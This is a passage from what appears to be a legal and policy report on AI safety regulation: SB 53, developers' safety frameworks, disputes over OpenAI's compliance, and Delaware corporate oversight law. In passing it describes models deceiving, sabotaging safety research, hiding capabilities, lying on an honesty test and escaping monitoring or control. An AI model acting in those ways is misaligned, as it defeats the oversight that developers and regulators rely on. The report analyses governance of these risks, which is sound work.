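In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without planning laws. The laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30 percent relative to what she would otherwise have expected, and made plants more likely to change their processes to pollute less. The effect lasted about six years.

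These results are strong evidence that a procedural duty can reduce harm even if the law sets no limit. But Bennear relied on the factories' own figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, so some of the improvement may be in the reporting only. The gains also faded, perhaps because the factories' planning first turned up cheap changes that saved money on chemicals, and these eventually ran out.

A similar duty might work well for an AI developer when a safeguard is also good for business. A company that studies how its agents escape from tests will probably find flaws it wants to fix anyway. But planning alone gives it much less reason to delay a profitable model because of a danger to strangers.

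### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to American civil rights law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that a law invites symbolic compliance when it is vague about what counts as obeying it, regulates procedures more than results and is weakly enforced. Employers respond by creating visible signs of compliance, such as an equal-opportunity office or a grievance procedure. Some of these change how the employer treats people, while others mainly protect the employer from criticism and lawsuits.

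Edelman argued that courts then treat these signs as evidence of compliance, so the companies the law is supposed to control help decide what it means. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues studied 1,024 federal employment decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over time to defer to an employer's procedures without asking whether they worked.

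The frontier AI laws have all three features that Edelman described. They leave developers to define acceptable risk, they mostly regulate procedures, and their maximum penalties are small for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer sued for negligence after a disaster could show the jury years of clean Illinois audits. The Illinois act preserves people's rights under other laws, so the audits would not be a complete defence, but a jury might easily mistake good paperwork for reasonable care. The early version of SB 813 would have gone further by writing an advantage for certified developers into the law.

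Edelman's account is compatible with some internal procedures being useful. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black employees in management, but making particular people or committees responsible for progress worked much better. This makes the Illinois auditor's review of senior safety staff one of the more promising parts of the audit. If the auditor reports that the head of safety has no power to delay a release, outsiders will learn more than they would from a list of completed forms.

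Defenders of audits can also reply that legislators need information before they can write good substantive standards. The Toxics Release Inventory's first national figures, for example, showed that factories had released about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987. Supporters of stricter limits used that figure in the debate that led Congress to expand federal controls in 1990. Audits could similarly show which safeguards AI developers already maintain, and give a state some idea of what it could reasonably require of all of them. California's proposal for mandatory testing would need this kind of evidence.

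The value of the Illinois audits will depend on what information reaches the state. Auditors will measure each developer against that developer's own framework, so two clean reports may describe very different levels of protection. Redactions may also hide the test results that officials would need to compare them. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency must include any recommended changes to the act in its yearly incident report, and it could start by recommending that the state receive the full audit reports.

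## Laws that enforce a developer's own safety framework

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer violates its framework, but cannot make the developer promise more than it wants to. How well the framework protects people outside the company therefore depends on what the developer chooses to write and whether anyone enforces it.

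### From a promise to a duty

AI companies published safety frameworks before any law required them. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the major American developers promised governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit that they would maintain such frameworks and follow them. Gallagher works for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies. The Midas Project brought both of the 2026 complaints against OpenAI described below.

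A developer's safety framework could have little force when no law enforced it. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. The company faced little immediate risk other than embarrassment, because no state frontier AI law was in effect and the European Commission could not enforce the EU AI Act's duties, which had begun to apply that month, for another year.

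Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework, so it cannot abandon a commitment while telling customers that it still honours it. The attorney general can also base a lawsuit on the framework's text. Proving that a release was careless would require expert witnesses and some view of what the whole industry ought to do, but if the developer promised filters that withstand a month of attack, the attorney general only has to show that the developer's testers got through them in two days.

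California has used this technique before. A 2003 state law requires commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy, and penalizes sites that break their own policies. It does not limit how much information a site may collect. Under that law alone, a site can sell its visitors' data if its policy says so.

An AI developer has similar freedom to set its own standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company to "appropriate safety mitigations" and to holding back any model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". OpenAI decides what is acceptable by weighing the scale and likelihood of harm against the strength of its safeguards, and the document contains no figure or test that an outsider could apply. An attorney general who thought a released model was too dangerous would probably have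 to show that OpenAI had thought so too.

The firmest commitments in the document are procedural. OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, to review the framework at least every 12 months, and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. A court could enforce any of these without deciding whether a model is safe.

OpenAI can also rewrite the document. Its legal department oversees updates, and material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "for oversight", a phrase that does not clearly give the committee a veto.

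The maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny for companies of this size. When Gallagher wrote, investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion, or 730,000 times that amount. Even the combined penalties for several violations would be small by comparison. A finding that a company had broken its safety commitments might cost it more than the penalty, by driving away customers or helping plaintiffs in other lawsuits.

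### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The commitments at issue were in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to rate how dangerous a model's capabilities are in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The framework required OpenAI to put safeguards in place before releasing a model rated High in any area (Fortune, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

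According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), The Midas Project claimed that some of those safeguards were missing. Its main complaint was about safeguards against misalignment, which protect against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group argued that the Preparedness Framework required these safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk.

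OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, whose wording it called "ambiguous". It said it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the system card.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the AI writers Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. She adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. This acknowledgment suggests that the text did not clearly support the company's position.

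The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI answered that it had found no such capability, relying on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

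An attorney general would normally have to prove a breach, so uncertainty about the model's autonomy would not be a violation by itself. But OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, and it treated the model as High anyway. It did not take the same precaution on autonomy, where doing so would have triggered further safeguards on OpenAI's own reading, and relied on the substitute tests instead.

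The Midas Project also argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This is the group's hardest argument for OpenAI to answer, because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have amended it in January by publishing the change and the reason for it.

A court could read an ambiguous framework for or against the developer. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they also tend to read penalty provisions narrowly. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover breaches of the framework itself, so if OpenAI honestly misread its framework, the exception might protect what it wrote in the system card but not the release.

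After the break-in at Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. The break-in shows that these safeguards matter in practice. It involved different models, however, so it does not establish that the February complaint was right.

### The missing risk tiers

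OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 and described it as an explanation of how its practices align with new legal requirements. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document still has legal force because OpenAI designates it, in the text, as the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53.

The framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each risk except manipulation. For example, a model reaches the highest tier for loss of control if it surpasses the best human experts at most complex projects and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably rule out an escape from human control.

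In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards also had no sections for the four categories.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and it repeated that the newer document explains how those practices fit the regulations.

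Both sides can cite the framework's wording. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also wrote, "We also publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting". Neither sentence expressly promises to publish a tier. But OpenAI also wrote, without that qualification, that when it decides whether to accept a risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". The company has therefore arguably committed itself to working out the tiers, and the dispute is about whether the published "details" must include them.

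The complaint is stronger for some categories than for others:

| Risk | Tiers in the framework | What OpenAI published for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | No tier, but a rating of Critical under the Preparedness Framework |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Three | No tier, but an assessment under the Preparedness Framework |
| Harmful manipulation | None; OpenAI calls its approach exploratory | No tier and no separate section |
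| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | No tier, but a discussion of human control and of monitoring |

Readers can infer the missing tier for cyber offence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This is very close to the framework's description of Tier 3. OpenAI had no tiers to assign for harmful manipulation.

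Loss of control is the difficult category for OpenAI because, according to the Midas Project, the company's Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of the dispute, Astra's safety documents do discuss whether people can control and direct the model, and describe a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour in real time. The documents do not place the model in a tier.

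One argument against OpenAI does not depend on tiers. OpenAI states in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and SB 53 requires summaries of such assessments. OpenAI therefore either had to publish a summary of its estimate for Astra or broke the framework by not making one. Its best answer would be that the discussion of control and monitoring is that summary. A court would need to see the underlying assessment to judge whether this is true.

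Even a clear win for the Midas Project would change little about Astra, because OpenAI's framework does not require particular safeguards for any tier. OpenAI could announce that a model was in Tier 3 for loss of control and release it the same day, as long as it judged the remaining risk acceptable and documented why. This conflicts with Nolan and Forlini's statement that OpenAI has committed itself to different mitigations for each tier, and with the Midas Project's objection that outsiders cannot tell whether Astra has the safeguards its tier requires.

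### Enforcement so far

No action for a penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, though this does not mean the attorney general has rejected the complaints. His office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

California relied on general law when it sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards, which is close to the conduct that SB 53 penalizes. According to IBTimes UK, the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far below SB 53's maximum. It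 is also seeking court orders, which SB 53 does not expressly offer.

Another gap, according to Gallagher, is that no independent body can settle a dispute about a framework before a model ships. GPT-5.3-Codex was already in use when the Midas Project complained, so a ruling against OpenAI years later could punish the release but not prevent it.

### How Anthropic withdrew a commitment

A developer can avoid breaking a commitment by withdrawing it or by leaving it out of the legally binding document, and Anthropic did both within a few months.

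In Gallagher's view, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been the strongest safety commitment by any frontier developer. Under the policy, Anthropic would put a specified safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but did not use this policy as its framework under the law. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding mitigations.

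In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said that policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make commitments alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead".

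SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from removing the pause, because the pause was in the voluntary document. Even if it had been in the binding framework, Anthropic could have removed it by amending the framework and publishing its reasons. Anthropic explained the removal even though the act did not require it to.

An attorney general could argue that a company may not choose which of its documents is binding. SB 53 describes a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description. But the act requires only one framework, so a court might well accept the company's choice. OpenAI may have more trouble separating its documents, because it wrote in the Frontier Governance Framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices".

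### Whether binding frameworks promise less

Vague commitments are much harder to break than precise ones, so a company's lawyers have good reason to dislike precise commitments in a binding document. Enforceable frameworks are therefore likely to contain less than voluntary ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI fit this prediction. Each company wrote a new document for regulators and kept its voluntary policy, and neither new document ties specific safeguards to its tiers. But these are only two companies, and the description of Anthropic's document comes from a group that campaigns for stricter rules.

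The law does seem to have widened the range of risks that OpenAI addresses in its framework, even though its promises about how to handle them are vague. The framework covers loss of control and harmful manipulation because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to address them. The Midas Project's own September complaint is based on the lack of a loss-of-control assessment in OpenAI's voluntary framework.

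Anthropic's withdrawal of the pause is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the company removed the pause from a document that no frontier law enforced, and Karnofsky and Kaplan both blamed competition. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024, before any of the state laws existed, that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

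Publicity and rivalry may instead lead developers to promise more. A developer that wants to appeal to cautious customers, staff or regulators can advertise a stronger framework than its competitors have, and they may then copy it. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Gallagher cites. Immediate penalties cannot explain these frameworks, because no state frontier law was yet in effect and the European Commission could not yet impose fines. Rivalry could explain them, but the Seoul promises, the EU's new duties and the prospect of enforcement may explain them equally well.

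The contents of the frameworks give this prediction less support. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The criteria adapt risk-management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent.

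These scores are low, but the standard is demanding, and a young industry would probably do badly on it whatever its incentives. The gap between the leader and the median is more informative. Copying a rival's written commitments takes little effort, so the gap suggests that most companies saw little benefit in matching the leader or did not want to be bound by the same commitments.

Competition can also lead developers to weaken their safety commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". One argument for the clause is that a single cautious company may do little for public safety if an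 equally capable but less careful rival serves the same customers. But the clause also makes OpenAI's commitment depend partly on how its least careful competitor behaves.

It is harder to say whether legal force makes companies keep their promises. The scores measure what the documents contain, not what companies did afterwards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited. The Midas Project looks for and collects suspected breaches, so its cases cannot show how often companies break their promises.

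Another of its cases dates from after SB 53 took effect. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. It later said it had carried out additional evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing supports that inference, but the jump in performance may have had another cause.

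In these cases the companies argue about what the wording of their frameworks covers, rather than claiming a right to ignore them. xAI did the same before SB 53 existed, so the disputes alone do not show that penalties have changed behaviour. Researchers could test more directly whether companies now promise less by scoring the 2026 frameworks on the same 65 criteria, as long as they scored binding and voluntary documents separately.

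## Shareholder inspection and directors' oversight duty

A shareholder in an AI developer can sometimes obtain internal documents that the frontier laws let the company keep from the public. This right comes from the corporate law of the state where the company is incorporated. Anthropic, Alphabet (Google's parent) and OpenAI's main operating company are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their shareholders may see and when those shareholders may sue directors.

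### From suspicion to lawsuit

A pension fund that owns shares in a developer might read that the company's models have broken into other firms' computers, and suspect that the directors ignored the danger. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets the fund demand to inspect the company's "books and records" if it has a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to its interest as a shareholder. Investigating possible wrongdoing or mismanagement qualifies, but the fund must also show a credible basis for its suspicion, which is some evidence from which a court could infer that either occurred.

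Courts have set a low standard for shareholders who want to inspect company records. *A New Caremark Era* (Shapira, 2021) describes how Facebook shareholders demanded records after journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data. The court accepted that press reports could be sufficient evidence and ordered Facebook to hand over emails from Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg. In a 2020 case about the opioid distributor AmerisourceBergen, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that shareholders need not show that the suspected wrongdoing would support a lawsuit.

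If the documents suggest that the directors failed, the fund can bring a derivative claim, in which a shareholder pursues a claim that belongs to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the fund must persuade the court with specific facts that the board cannot be trusted with the decision, for example because most of the directors could themselves be liable. It must do this before discovery, when the court makes each side hand over its documents. Without an earlier inspection, the fund would have to rely on outside information to describe what the directors knew.

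*Information Litigation in Corporate Law* (Geis, 2019) describes three successive disputes in a shareholder suit against directors: whether the shareholder can get the company's documents, whether the shareholder may pursue the company's claim, and whether the directors breached a duty. The first alone can take years. Walmart, for example, fought shareholders for three years over documents about alleged bribery in Mexico.

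### Two forms of oversight claim

Before 1996, Delaware directors could assume that all was well as long as no one reported a problem. That year a judge, William Allen, reviewed the settlement of a shareholder suit against the directors of Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system for reporting such problems to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*.

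A Caremark claim can take two forms. In a no-system claim, the shareholder alleges that the directors utterly failed to set up any system for reporting problems to them. In an ignored-warning claim, the shareholder alleges that the directors had such a system but consciously ignored its warnings. Both require bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless.

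The leading no-system case is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in June 2019. Blue Bell, a large American ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. A lower court had dismissed a shareholder's claim because Blue Bell had some food-safety controls, and he seemed to be complaining only that they had not worked.

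The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because the company's controls did not extend to the board. According to JD Supra, the directors had no committee for food safety, no regular process for managers to report to them about it, and no schedule for discussing it. Blue Bell argued that government inspectors already visited its plants. Jones Day's *Delaware Court Reinforces Directors Oversight* (2019) reports that the court replied that nominal compliance with regulations "does not imply that the board implemented a system". Directors have wide discretion over the system's design, according to Skadden (2019), but they must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to have one.

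Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single faulty sensor forced the aircraft down. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021) let shareholders pursue claims that the directors had failed to set up a system for monitoring safety and had ignored a warning. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee, which handled general risk, never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between its development and its grounding. The warning was the first crash, after which the aircraft kept flying.

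*In re Citigroup* (2009) limited the oversight duty. Shareholders argued that Citigroup's directors had overlooked signs of trouble in the market for risky mortgages, at a cost of billions of dollars. The court dismissed the oversight claim because the duty does not make directors liable for misjudging a business risk. It also rejected the inference, which Shapira quotes, that if a company has large losses, its directors must have breached their duties.

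### How inspection revived oversight claims

For two decades courts dismissed most Caremark claims early, and scholars called the duty toothless. Then four claims, including *Marchand*, survived motions to dismiss within about a year. Shapira attributes much of the change to shareholders' inspection rights under Section 220. Courts had urged shareholders to use these rights before suing and had made them easier to use.

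Two lawsuits over the same accounting problems at Kandi Technologies, a maker of vehicle parts, illustrate the argument. One investor sued in a federal court in New York three days after the company announced the problems, and lost. Another spent more than a year fighting for documents, then filed a 116-page complaint in Delaware, which the court allowed to proceed in *Hughes v. Hu* (2020). The comparison is imperfect because, as Shapira acknowledges, federal securities suits must meet different pleading rules.

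Shapira also concedes that access to emails does not explain the four successes. In *Marchand* and *Hughes*, the shareholders relied on what was missing from the board's records. Shareholders relied mostly on formal board papers in *Clovis* (2019), about a company that overstated the results of a cancer drug, and in *Chou* (2020), about a drug distributor whose subsidiary illegally repackaged leftover cancer medicine. They could have obtained those papers under the older, stricter reading of Section 220. The habit of inspecting records before suing seems to have mattered more than the kind of document obtained.

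This bears on how much Delaware took away when it amended Section 220 on March 25, 2025. The number of inspection lawsuits had risen thirteenfold in recent years, according to research Geis cites, and companies complained of the cost. The old law did not define "books and records". The new one gives a closed list, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Overview of the DGCL's Newly-Enacted Safe Harbor Procedures and Books and Records* (2025) explains:

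| | Before the amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Board and committee minutes | Available | Available |
| Emails and text messages | Often available if necessary to the shareholder's purpose | Only if the shareholder shows a compelling need, and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary |
| Annual financial statements | No fixed time limit | Past three years |
| Missing minutes | Courts could order other records | Courts may order the functional equivalent, if necessary and essential |
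| Confidentiality and redaction | Courts set the terms case by case | The company may restrict how the shareholder uses the documents, and remove passages unrelated to the purpose |

The statute's list also includes materials that directors received in connection with a board decision. Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware firm that welcomes the changes, says the listed records are the ones most relevant to how a company is run.

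The new rules have little effect on a claim that the board had no oversight system, because the main evidence for that claim is often what the minutes leave out. They may do more to weaken a claim that directors ignored a warning. Lawyers usually write minutes carefully after the meeting, whereas a director's email may record what she thought of a warning on the day she received it. A shareholder must now come close to proving a need for such emails without having read them.

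### The argument about lawful dangers

The frontier AI laws mostly leave the acceptable level of risk to the developer, which creates a difficulty for shareholders who hope to use these tools to make AI safer. It can be put as an argument:

1. Oversight claims succeed mainly when a company breaks the law or its board neglects a safety risk central to the business.
2. Where no statute sets a level of safety, directors who knowingly accept a lawful danger have little to breach.
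3. So an inspection can give a shareholder documents that describe the danger without giving her a claim.

The decided cases fit the opening premise well:

| Case | What went wrong | Law behind the claim | Did the oversight claim survive dismissal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marchand* | Listeria in ice cream | Federal food-safety law | Yes |
| *Clovis* | Overstated results for a cancer drug | Federal rules on drug trials | Yes |
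| *Chou* | Repackaged cancer medicine | Drug-safety laws | Yes |
| *Boeing* | Two aircraft crashes | Federal aircraft-safety rules | Yes, against the directors |
| *Citigroup* | Losses on risky mortgages | None; the claim concerned business risk | No |

A shareholder of a drug company lost for a similar reason in *Wilkin v. Narachi* (2018). The judge found that the shareholder had not identified "a single legal obligation that directors violated", according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Dismisses Derivative Suit Despite Board's Failure to Follow Best Practices* (2018).

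One reply is that *Marchand* rests on safety itself, and that food regulation was incidental. This reply has good support. The court did not accept compliance with food regulations as a substitute for board oversight. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) quote the court as listing a company's "operational viability" among the things directors must monitor, alongside legal compliance and financial performance. Safety affects the viability of a company that sells only ice cream, whatever the regulations require, because the company cannot survive if customers think its product might kill them.

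But the court also called food safety Blue Bell's "most central consumer safety and legal compliance issue" (quoted in Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, 2019, *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout*). It did not need to separate safety from law, because selling contaminated food is illegal. Safety and legal compliance also overlapped for Boeing's directors, since an airliner needs federal approval to carry passengers.

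The closest case involved SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian hackers had used in 2020 to reach thousands of its customers. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, treated cybersecurity as critical to such a company but dismissed the oversight claim. The shareholders had not alleged that SolarWinds broke any law, and the court found no bad faith in the board's weak oversight. It left open whether directors could be liable in some extreme case. The board had committees responsible for cybersecurity, so the decision does not settle what would happen to directors who had no oversight system.

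*Marchand* probably does apply to a lawful danger if the danger is central to the business and the board made no attempt to learn about it. This exception to the second premise is narrow, because directors need only try to stay informed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which mainly concerns companies that use AI, likewise says that courts ask whether directors made a sustained, good-faith effort to understand and supervise a system, and do not judge the quality of the algorithm. In this report's terms, the oversight duty is procedural, so a board can satisfy it and still approve a dangerous model.

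The second premise also assumes that a danger is lawful unless a safety statute forbids it. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. Courts have let people sue AI companies under ordinary negligence and product-liability law, and Petrin argues that this exposure helps define what directors must watch. After a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what the companies' boards would do with that fact. A director who ignores such a verdict is ignoring a warning about the law as well as about safety.

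This reply is stronger after a verdict than before one. Until a court has ruled, directors can say in good faith that they thought the product was lawful, and the shareholder must prove bad faith. For a catastrophic risk, the first verdict would come too late to prevent the harm. Petrin accepts that it is hard to foresee harms that have not yet happened, and notes that no one has tested Delaware's oversight law on AI.

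### When the safety framework is law

SB 53 weakens the second premise more directly, because it makes a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework a violation of the act. Directors who learn that managers are breaking the framework and let them continue are knowingly tolerating a breach of law, which Delaware courts treat as disloyalty even if the breach is profitable. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, the owner of the Upper Big Branch mine, Judge Leo Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers".

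The frontier laws also make it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a breach, since California's quarterly whistleblower reports and, from 2028, the Illinois audits may alert them to it. A shareholder could then check the board minutes for a response.

A developer's framework may warrant the board's attention even though SB 53's penalties are small. In *Chou*, the court expected directors to follow up warnings about a subsidiary that brought in about $14 million, a tiny share of the parent's revenue. But that case involved patients' safety, and the company later paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fines. A claim over a missed deadline for publishing a summary would be much weaker.

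SB 53 therefore makes some otherwise lawful dangers unlawful, but the developer has considerable influence over which ones because it writes the framework and can change it.

The argument may overestimate how much shareholders can learn through inspection. A shareholder who can point only to a lawful danger may lack a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, and so never see the documents. She would have to present the danger as mismanagement, and a court might respond that accepting risk is part of a manager's job.

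Company records can be useful even when they don't lead to a viable claim. In 2014 Yahoo fired its chief operating officer after fourteen months, at a cost of about $60 million. According to Geis, a shareholder won access to many of the company's records, but the resulting suit was eventually dropped. A second suit led to an internal investigation, which found no viable claim against the directors but found that the board had not properly approved the dismissal. Yahoo adopted new procedures for setting pay.

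Publicity can also hurt a company. According to Shapira, Blue Bell had contained much of the damage to its reputation until the lawsuit revealed how little the board had discussed food safety and the press returned to the story. Investors can also use what they learn when they vote on directors. The 2025 amendments make publicity less likely by expressly letting companies impose confidentiality, though a complaint that quotes the documents may still become public.

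### A board that never hears about safety

The developer in the earlier example, whose testers got around a new model's filters in two days, is a Delaware corporation. Its board has committees for audit and pay but none for safety. The testers' report goes to the head of product, who releases the model. Criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital in Albany, and several banks cancel $2 billion in contracts with the developer.

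A pension fund that owns shares demands the board's minutes for the past five years. News reports of the attack and the company's published test summary may well give the fund a credible basis for the demand. The minutes cover revenue, hiring and contracts for computing power, but never mention dangerous capabilities or the safety framework. The fund needs no emails, because a court may infer that helpful evidence missing from a company's documents does not exist, as Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) reports.

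The fund would have a good chance of getting a no-system claim past a motion to dismiss. The developer could point to its safety team and published framework, but Blue Bell also had controls below the board. The developer's better argument would be that misuse by criminals is a business risk, as at SolarWinds. The fund could answer that the directors had no means of knowing whether the company was obeying SB 53, and that obeying it is a legal duty as well as a safety matter.

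Now change one fact. The head of safety sends the testers' report to the board, which discusses it for an hour and approves the release. The harm to the hospital is the same, but the no-system claim has gone. What remains depends on the framework:

- If it requires filters that withstand a month of attack, the directors have knowingly approved a violation of SB 53, and the fund has a strong ignored-warning claim.
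- If the board changed that requirement before approving the release, the claim becomes much weaker.
- If the framework asks only for "appropriate" filters, the directors have probably made a business judgement that a court will not revisit.

The directors in the last two cases knew more about the danger than the directors who never asked, and are less likely to be liable for it. Law firms wrote to clients with practical advice after each of the recent decisions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses the importance of documenting the board's work in records that the company can produce when shareholders request them. A board that reads safety reports regularly, as the duty encourages, may well make better decisions, and Shapira cites research suggesting that careful documentation improves deliberation. But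 the duty gives the board no particular reason to delay releasing the model.

### Whose loss the lawsuit repairs

If the pension fund wins, the money goes to the developer, and the hospital and its patients receive none of it. Zurn wrote in *Boeing* that the primary victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but that corporate law recognises "another set of victims", the company and its shareholders. The suit settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience, which may help future passengers.

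Because the claim belongs to the company, it can also pass to a buyer of the company. When another coal producer bought Massey Energy a year after the Upper Big Branch disaster, the claim passed to the buyer, and Massey's former shareholders could not continue their derivative suit.

Shareholders may not want to sue in any case. An accident that costs the company money, as at Blue Bell and Boeing, hurts them as well as the public, but they can gain when a danger is profitable and other people bear it. Shapira gives the example of pollution that regulators fail to punish, which can benefit shareholders while harming society. Investors would face the same temptation with a model that brings in billions of dollars while slightly raising the chance of a pandemic. Some developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects, but this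 duty does not give those people a right to inspect the company's records.

The oversight duty applies to privately held companies too, since Blue Bell was private, as Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes. But few people can use the inspection right at a privately held developer. Members of the public cannot buy its shares on an exchange, and start-ups often ask employees who receive shares to waive inspection. Geis would allow companies some freedom to modify inspection rights, because he thinks the rights are justified mainly as a way for shareholders to check on managers who might serve them badly.

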